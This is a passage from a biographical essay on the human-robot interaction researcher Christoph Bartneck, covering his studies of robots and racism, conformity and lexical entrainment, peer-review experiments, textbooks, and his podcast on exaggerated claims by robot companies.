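Bartneck presented *Robots and racism* at the HRI conference in Chicago in March 2018, after a review he described to Ackerman as unparalleled. Nine reviewers wrote about 6,000 words on a paper of about 5,000 words. The conference accepted it conditionally and assigned an editor to work through the objections with the team. He said most of the objections concerned language. Reviewers considered "Caucasian" and "color" inappropriate, and the team was told to replace "color" with "melanation". The team also faced accusations of sensationalism and tokenism.

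He proposed a panel discussion on the subject, which the organisers welcomed and then turned down. He arranged a smaller one within his own speaking slot, but the day before the talk the organisers told him to present the paper without it. Bartneck concluded that the field struggles with controversial subjects and that "harsh and ideology-driven criticism" discourages people from studying them.

This is only Bartneck's account, and the reviewers had some reason to care about wording in a study that depends on what people mean by "Black" and "White". Still, it is hard to see what the conference gained by preventing a discussion. Bartneck added that the method and statistics had never been in doubt. The reviewers may not have doubted them, but Ogunyale and colleagues presented their criticism of the method in the same month as his interview.

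A more basic objection is that a robot cannot have a race. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University and a co-author of the paper, replied in *Do robots have race?* (Sparrow, 2019). He argued that social scientists now mostly understand race as how people classify and treat each other, so a robot has a race if people treat it as though it had one. He also thought the worry about priming was slightly misplaced, because people's conscious views of a robot's race are part of what researchers want to know.

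Sparrow looked at 125 fairly humanlike robots in a public database and found that 90 were mostly white and only three mostly black or brown. Bartneck hoped that designers would respond to the study by making robots as diverse as the communities they serve. Sparrow was more cautious because most robots are built to serve and science fiction has long used them to stand for slaves, so dark-skinned household robots could reinforce an old stereotype. Yogeeswaran made a similar point about robots that look like one group and do all the cleaning, so a robot's job probably matters at least as much as its colour.

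### Whether people copy robots

Jürgen Brandstetter studied the influence of robots on people. With Bartneck and several linguists, he adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people gave wrong answers about the lengths of lines because everybody before them had. The fullest account is *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots* (Beckner, Racz and colleagues, 2016).

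Each participant sat at the end of a row, after either four actors or four NAO robots that wore different outfits and spoke with the actors' recorded voices. A screen showed five verbs, and each member of the row read one aloud and gave its past tense. The actors and robots always used the regular ending, even where it was wrong, as in "runned". Because the participant had a different verb from the others, conforming meant extending their pattern to a new word. A further group did the task alone. The table shows how often participants used the regular form:

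| Verbs | Alone | With four robots | With four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both forms acceptable (dived/dove) | 39% | 43% | 59% |
| Only the irregular form acceptable (ran) | 6% | 11% | 27% |

Participants conformed significantly to the people but not to the robots, and the same was true when they judged the lengths of lines. The robot group had only 19 people, however, so a small influence could easily have gone undetected, and the results for both kinds of verb were slightly in the direction of conformity.

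A year later Brandstetter, Beckner, Sandoval and Bartneck reported in *Persistent Lexical Entrainment in HRI* (2017) that robots can influence how people speak after all. In lexical entrainment, two speakers settle on the same word for something. For example, someone who normally says "shoe" starts to say "loafer" because the other speaker does. People adopted words from a robot they talked to, and the effect lasted after the interaction ended.

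The two results are compatible. Robots seem to have little influence as a peer group and rather more as conversation partners. In the first study, nobody talked to the robots, which only answered before the participant did, and going along with them meant saying something that sounded wrong. In the second, people had a conversation with the robot, where using the same word is useful and has no drawback. Beckner and colleagues had pointed out that people may copy a machine's words only because they doubt that it will understand other words. That would explain why people adopt a word during a conversation, but not so easily why they keep using it afterwards.

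Brandstetter and Bartneck (2017), in *Robots will dominate the use of our language*, used a computer simulation to estimate how robots' words could spread through a whole society. The simulation used a real network of human contacts and gave robots to some of its members. When 11% of the people owned a robot, 95% ended up using the robots' words. Robots had less effect if their owners were well connected, because such people hear many other speakers.

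*Right now we are all Truman*, a Spinoff interview from the same year, gives a political example: if robots in New Zealand consistently said "extreme weather events" instead of "global warming", about 400,000 of them would be enough for the country to adopt the term.

The word "consistently" matters a great deal here, because speakers who never adapt will eventually win over a population that always does, however few they are. In a much simpler model, each person copies one randomly chosen speaker in each round, and 11% of the speakers are robots that never change their word. The share of people who still use the old word then shrinks by 11% per round and falls below 5% after 26 rounds. With only 1% robots, this takes about 300 rounds.

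Real people do not always adapt. They may dislike a word, notice that somebody is pushing it, or hear a different one on the news. The simulation is good evidence that a few uniform machines could greatly affect vocabulary, but the 11% figure should not be taken as a forecast, and the title is far too confident. The experiment on past tenses does not refute the idea, because a word that starts with a robot's owner can spread further from person to person, and people do conform to each other.

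### Threat, trust and current projects

Bartneck and his group also studied why people might not want robots around. In *Can we control it?* (2017), Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck reported that people see autonomous robots as a practical threat to safety and resources, and also as a threat to human identity, because a machine that acts on its own makes humans seem less unique. Policies such as retraining or compensation might help somebody who fears for a job, but would do little for somebody who feels that robots diminish what it means to be human.

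His more recent papers are often about suspicion and deception. In 2024, he, Benjamin LeBrun and Andrew Vonasch reported that people reject free gifts from robots because they infer bad intentions. The dblp bibliography lists a replication study at the 2025 HRI conference on such "phantom costs", the hidden drawbacks that people suspect behind an offer. In *The Imitation Game According to Turing* (2025), he, Sharon Temtsin and two others returned to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. LeBrun, Temtsin, Vonasch and Bartneck had also studied how to detect AI-written answers in online questionnaires. Such answers are a problem for any research that relies on online participants, as both racism studies did.

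In January 2026 Bartneck advertised two unfunded doctoral projects. *The (Perceived) Robot Threat* (University of Canterbury, 2026) covers the two kinds of threat from the 2017 study. The student is to develop and test instruments that measure how people respond to robots and AI and track changes over time. Bartneck took on the same task with the Godspeed questionnaires, and the criticism of them applies here too. People who worry about robots taking jobs may well also worry about human identity, so the student will have to show that the scales for the two threats measure different things before anyone compares their scores.

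The other project, *Bullshit Machines* (University of Canterbury, 2026), is about why people believe clearly impossible statements from robots and other AI systems. Bartneck blames a mismatch between what people think a robot can do and what it can really do. In 2008, he and his co-authors had similarly warned that people would expect a robot with an emotional face to understand emotions. The student is to examine how persuasiveness, trust and status affect the problem, and how to design robots that people trust exactly as much as they should. Such robots are difficult to design because a system may be reliable on one subject and wrong on the next, while its voice and face stay the same.

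## Conferences, peer review, textbooks and public teaching

Bartneck has helped to run conferences and journals in his field, and has studied how well they choose what to publish. In 2007 he and Takayuki Kanda presented "HRI Caught on Film", a session of research videos at the HRI conference, and Bartneck presented another in 2008. He co-edited the proceedings of the 2011 International Conference on Social Robotics. He has been an associate editor of the *International Journal of Social Robotics* since 2009, the year it published the Godspeed questionnaires, and held the same position at the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies* from 2010 to 2020.

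The HRI conference took place in Christchurch from 7 to 10 March 2016. Bartneck chaired it with Yukie Nagai, Ana Paiva and Selma Šabanović, and dblp's *11th HRI 2016* (2016) lists the same four as editors of the proceedings. Scoop published an announcement that people elsewhere could log in to robots at the venue, steer them and watch the talks.

HRI's *Program* (2016) lists 45 full papers for the Christchurch conference. Bartneck, Sandoval and Brandstetter presented their study of whether a robot can bribe a person, and Robert Sparrow, later a co-author of the racism study, gave a keynote called "Kicking a Robot Dog". The next year's conference accepted 51 of 211 submissions, or 24%, according to HRI's *Outcome of PC Meeting, Nov 17-19, 2016* (2016). At that rate, Christchurch would have had about 190 submissions. The conference had grown a good deal since its 2010 meeting in Osaka, which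 accepted 26 of 124.

### Two citation studies of the HRI conference

Bartneck published a statistical history of the conference's first five years in 2011. He entered all 161 full papers from 2006 to 2010 into a database and looked up each paper's citation count in March 2010. To compare countries and laboratories, he gave each paper one credit, divided equally among its authors.

American organisations earned about 65% of the credit. Japan was a clear second, largely because of ATR, where Kanda, Hiroshi Ishiguro and Norihiro Hagita had written 20 papers together. ATR supported the study, but a simple count leaves little room for favouritism. The papers from 2006 had an average of 23.5 citations each, compared with 6.0 for that year's papers from Ro-Man, an older rival conference.

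An internal report for 2009 and 2010 gave very uneven acceptance rates:

| Region of the first author | Papers accepted |
|---|---|
| North America | 30.5% |
| Japan | 21.5% |
| Europe | 7% |
| Asia and Oceania apart from Japan | 5% |

Most members of the programme committee, which makes the final decisions, also worked in the United States. Bartneck did not conclude that the committee was biased, because he had too little data for a proper test and Europeans may have been sending their best work elsewhere. He suggested moving the committee's meeting along with the conference, since researchers without travel money could not easily join a committee that met in the United States.

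He also counted how many of the papers acknowledged money from the US military, and found that about 20% did. Bartneck wrote that he was not convinced new weapons would contribute to world peace, and calculated that the $694 billion the United States had spent on the Iraq war would have given every Iraqi $22,387, or 28 years' average income. He wanted researchers to decide consciously how close to the killing they were willing to be, but did not ask the conference to refuse such papers. An official responsible for the profession's code of ethics told him that it allowed weapons for self-defence. Bartneck replied that researchers cannot control whether others will use their work only for that.

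For the 2008 conference, the committee had chosen 24 papers for talks and 24 others of the same length for posters, but the proceedings printed them all alike. The study found that the papers with talks later averaged 7.7 citations and those with posters 7.4. Bartneck took this as some evidence that the conference could risk accepting slightly imperfect papers. However, each group had only 24 papers and citations varied widely within each group, so the data are also compatible with a gap of three citations in either direction.

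He returned to the question using the reviewers' actual scores in *Reviewers’ scores do not predict impact* (2016), which appeared in print in 2017. A logistic regression that estimated the probability of acceptance from the scores predicted the decision correctly for 85.5% of the papers, but the scores had no significant correlation with the citations that papers later received.

The 85.5% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because at a conference that accepts about a quarter of its submissions, predicting rejection every time would be right about 75% of the time. The committee evidently considered more than the scores, and whether that was good or bad depends on what else it considered.

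The lack of correlation between scores and citations is harder to interpret, because rejected papers do not appear in the proceedings. Bartneck could therefore compare the two only for accepted papers, which mostly had high scores. If scores and later citations correlated at 0.30 across all submissions, both followed a normal distribution, and the committee simply took the top 24% by score, the correlation among accepted papers would be only about 0.15. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 350 accepted papers, more than twice as many as the conference published in its first five years.

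So reviewers may well be unable to tell which accepted papers will become influential. That is different from being unable to tell a good paper from a bad one, so the study's title is too strong. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. For example, one questionnaire is widely used despite its known faults.

### Experiments on peer review

In *Peer Review Review*, a talk he gave in Christchurch in October 2023, Bartneck (2024) described more direct tests of peer review. He had looked for both ways it can fail: rejecting good papers and accepting bad ones.

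For the good papers he copied a 1982 experiment by the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci. They took 12 published articles from prestigious American departments, replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", and sent each article back to the journal that had published it. The journals detected three of the resubmissions and rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious faults in method. Since these journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions, a lottery would have rejected about seven of the nine. The reviewers may have chosen little better than a lottery would, or they may have trusted famous universities more than unknown institutions.

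Bartneck tried the same with 12 papers at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. An email on his slides dates the attempt to 2013. He changed the titles, rewrote the abstracts, invented authors with their own email accounts and disguised his internet address. The organisers noticed within weeks. He asked them to let the reviews go ahead, but they stopped the experiment once they found out who he was. He said they also investigated him and wanted to expel him from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional body behind the conference, though nothing came of it.

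Bartneck complained that the conference had no interest in examining itself. The organisers had a fair case, though, because the papers belonged to other people and would have taken up the time of reviewers who had not agreed to take part. Detecting the copies was also what a good review process should do.

Bartneck's next idea was a journal that would automatically accept any paper other journals had rejected three times, and print it with the reviews and the author's reply. The journal received no submissions in its first year. He concluded that no scientist wanted to admit to a rejection.

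He also examined the programme committee of the HRI conference, about 50 people who flew to one city to discuss the papers. He estimated the cost of travel and hotels at 200,000 dollars, not counting salaries. He compared the ranking of the papers before and after the meeting and found that the meeting had changed eight decisions, all about borderline papers, at a cost of 25,000 dollars each. The organisers told him that his experiment was illegal because they had not known about it. He calculated the cost per change as if changing decisions were the only use of such a meeting. Confirming a decision after a proper discussion also has some value, although perhaps less than 200,000 dollars.

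In 2016 Bartneck received an invitation to a conference on nuclear physics, a subject he knew little about. He wrote an abstract by starting sentences on his iPhone with words such as "atomic" and "nuclear" and letting autocomplete choose the rest. It includes the sentence "Power is not a great place for a good time." He added the first picture he found on Wikipedia and signed the abstract "Iris Pear" of Umbria Polytech University, with Apple's street address. The page still carried the heading of a conference on fibromyalgia. The organisers accepted the abstract within hours and invited Iris Pear to speak.

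Newspapers in several countries reported the joke. It is good evidence about that conference, where nobody can have read the abstract, but weak evidence about peer review at the HRI conference or CHI, which reject most submissions. Bartneck treated such conferences as businesses that make their money from authors' fees. He later submitted another nonsense paper to a robotics conference in Rome and interviewed the organisers about how carefully they reviewed papers. When he then told them what they had accepted, they hung up. He keeps a public list of conferences and journals of this kind.

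Bartneck blames all these troubles on academic life having become too competitive. According to British figures he cited, only about 3.5% of people with a doctorate reach a permanent academic post and fewer than 0.5% become professors. He argued that people who are always competing cannot stop to discuss the rules, and that some start to invent data. This would explain why nobody sent him a rejected paper, but it is a weaker explanation for the CHI organisers' objection to fake papers.

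### Textbooks

Bartneck wrote *Human-Robot Interaction: An Introduction* (2020) with five people he had worked with or was working with: Tony Belpaeme, Friederike Eyssel, Kanda, his doctoral student Merel Keijsers, and Šabanović. The University of Canterbury's *NZ researchers lead new international book on Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) calls it the first textbook on the subject. The six met in New Zealand for a "book sprint" and wrote the first draft in five days, then took another year to finish it.

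Students come to the subject from different disciplines, so a teacher cannot assume that they all know how a motor works or how to run an experiment. The book therefore explains how robots work and how to design and evaluate them, with further chapters on speech, nonverbal communication, emotion and ethics. Each chapter can be read on its own, so teachers can choose the ones their students need, and each ends with discussion questions. A German edition followed, and a Chinese one was in preparation. In *Second Edition Writing Workshop*, Bartneck announced a second edition, then planned for 2023, with a new chapter, some expanded sections and exercises for students.

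Bartneck wrote *An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI* (2021) with Christoph Lütge, Alan Wagner and Sean Welsh. It discusses responsibility through cases such as a fatal self-driving car crash. The carmaker, the supplier of a sensor, the programmers and the owner may all have contributed, so it can be hard to find anybody who was clearly at fault. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. If a court requires proof of negligence, the victim's family may get nothing, but under strict liability the maker of a defective product has to pay for the harm even if nobody was careless.

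Strict liability settles who pays, which is probably what the family needs most, but not who deserves blame. The family may still have to show that the car was defective, which is difficult if the software usually drives well and nobody can say exactly why it failed this time.

*Robots in Education* (2021), which Bartneck wrote with ten colleagues, introduces teachers and students to robots as tutors, classroom companions and teaching tools. His LEGO books include *The Complete LEGO Minifigure Catalog 1975–2015*, the result of five years of cataloguing. He also used the collection in a 2013 study of about 6,000 figures, which found that their faces had become angrier since the 1990s.

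### The podcast and the promises of robot companies

Bartneck started the Human-Robot Interaction Podcast in March 2019 with an episode on autonomous vehicles, and had released 35 episodes by October 2025. He interviews philosophers, engineers, psychologists and artists about their research and careers. Some episodes, such as "Why do all social robots fail in the market?" (2020), deal with failure. Four of the eight episodes from 2024 are about humanoid robots or what companies say about them.

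In one of these, *Puffery, Bullshit and Lies*, Bartneck and Allan (2024) asked when a company's optimism becomes dishonest. Their guests were the psychologist John Petrocelli and the marketing professor Nick Lee. The definition of bullshit comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Dwain Allan has also written papers with Bartneck on how people perceive robots.

| Term | Meaning | Bartneck's example |
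|---|---|---|
| Puffery | An exaggeration so obvious that no reasonable person would believe it, which the law allows in advertising | A Boston Dynamics robot drinks beer in a commercial |
| Bullshit | A statement by somebody who does not care whether it is true | A television channel presents the scripted answers of the robot Sophia as a real interview |
| Lie | A statement by somebody who knows the truth and wants to mislead | Tesla calls its driver assistance "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" |

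On the last example, Bartneck argued that such names suggest a car that drives itself, at level 4 or 5 of the usual scale, whereas buyers get level 2, at which the driver must constantly supervise the car. The name matters for responsibility because a driver who believes it may stop watching the road. But calling it a lie requires knowing what Tesla's managers intended, which Bartneck inferred from their knowledge of the cars. Petrocelli was milder about Tesla's head, Elon Musk, whom he considered about as much of a bullshitter as the average person.

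Tesla had also shown its humanoid robot Optimus folding a T-shirt while an employee controlled it remotely. Allan objected that researchers routinely do this. They call it the Wizard of Oz method, and several of the Godspeed studies with NAO had used it. Bartneck replied that researchers tell their participants about it afterwards, whereas Tesla used its videos to inform investors and the public.

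Lee pointed out that the law on puffery assumes a reasonable person who recognises the exaggeration, and some people will not. The episode opens with a woman who is terrified of humanoid robots because she believes they are conscious, and Bartneck suggested that the way companies talk about robots contributes to such fears. Her beliefs came mainly from the Bible, so she is a poor example of the influence of advertising. Still, the general point seems right. Exaggeration about robots is harder to recognise than the claim that an energy drink gives people wings, because few people know how hard it is for a robot to fold a shirt.

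Bartneck (2024) compared these claims with an older one in *Where Are The Robots We Were Promised?*, a talk he published that November. In 1966 the BBC showed "Able Mabel", a robot meant to do the housework and announce visitors. Its inventor, Meredith Thring, said he needed only a million pounds to build it. The robot in the film was a puppet. Bartneck thought Musk was promising much the same machine almost sixty years later, and told the audience it would take another hundred years.

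He included himself. At Philips he had worked on the iCat, which he called the first social robot and which is now in the company's museum. That description is a little generous, since Okada had presented Muu in 2000. He also admitted that his own grant applications were full of bullshit, because funders expect promises about results that nobody can know in advance. He did not expect his research to have any effect on New Zealand for 20 years.

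The estimate of a hundred years is the weakest part of the talk. Bartneck noted that the household robot seems very close now that a robot body can be combined with a language model, but that people had felt equally close in 1966. In 1966, however, nobody had a machine that could hold a conversation, and by late 2026 AI has improved so much that a century looks far too long. Better language models do not resolve his doubts about hardware. He said that motors had hardly become cheaper or stronger, and that walking robots ran for only an hour or two on a battery.

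He also questioned whether a robot needs a human shape. Wheels are safer and simpler than legs, and a gauge that sends its reading by radio is a more direct solution than a robot dog that walks through a power plant to read it. The usual argument for a humanoid is that homes are built for human bodies, with drawers and shelves at human height. Bartneck accepted that robots should ideally adapt to people in this way, but thought engineers could not yet build such robots.

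In January 2026 he carried the theme into his research with the doctoral project on "bullshit machines".

### Work that people should keep

Bartneck said in the 2024 talk that people should automate the work they do not want to do. By this rule, a robot vacuum cleaner is a good idea, but a piano-playing robot is silly because people play music for pleasure, and a synthesiser is also cheaper.

Companies often justify humanoid robots with a shortage of workers in warehouses and in the care of old people. Bartneck asked why these jobs are hard to fill, and suggested better pay and working conditions. That is a good answer to a warehouse company whose workers keep leaving, but a weaker one to the argument he attributed to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that an ageing society will not have enough people to look after the old. Higher pay can attract carers from other jobs, but it does not add people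 of working age.

His second objection concerned the care of old people, which includes conversation and human contact as well as meals and cleaning. He feared that a robot companion would be "replacing one loneliness with another". His own rule does not support this objection, because he also thought many people would be glad to hand the care of their parents to a machine. The objection needs a different principle, that the wishes of the person receiving the care count too. On that principle, a robot that changes the sheets to give a nurse time to talk would be welcome, but not one that does the talking so that the nurse can leave.
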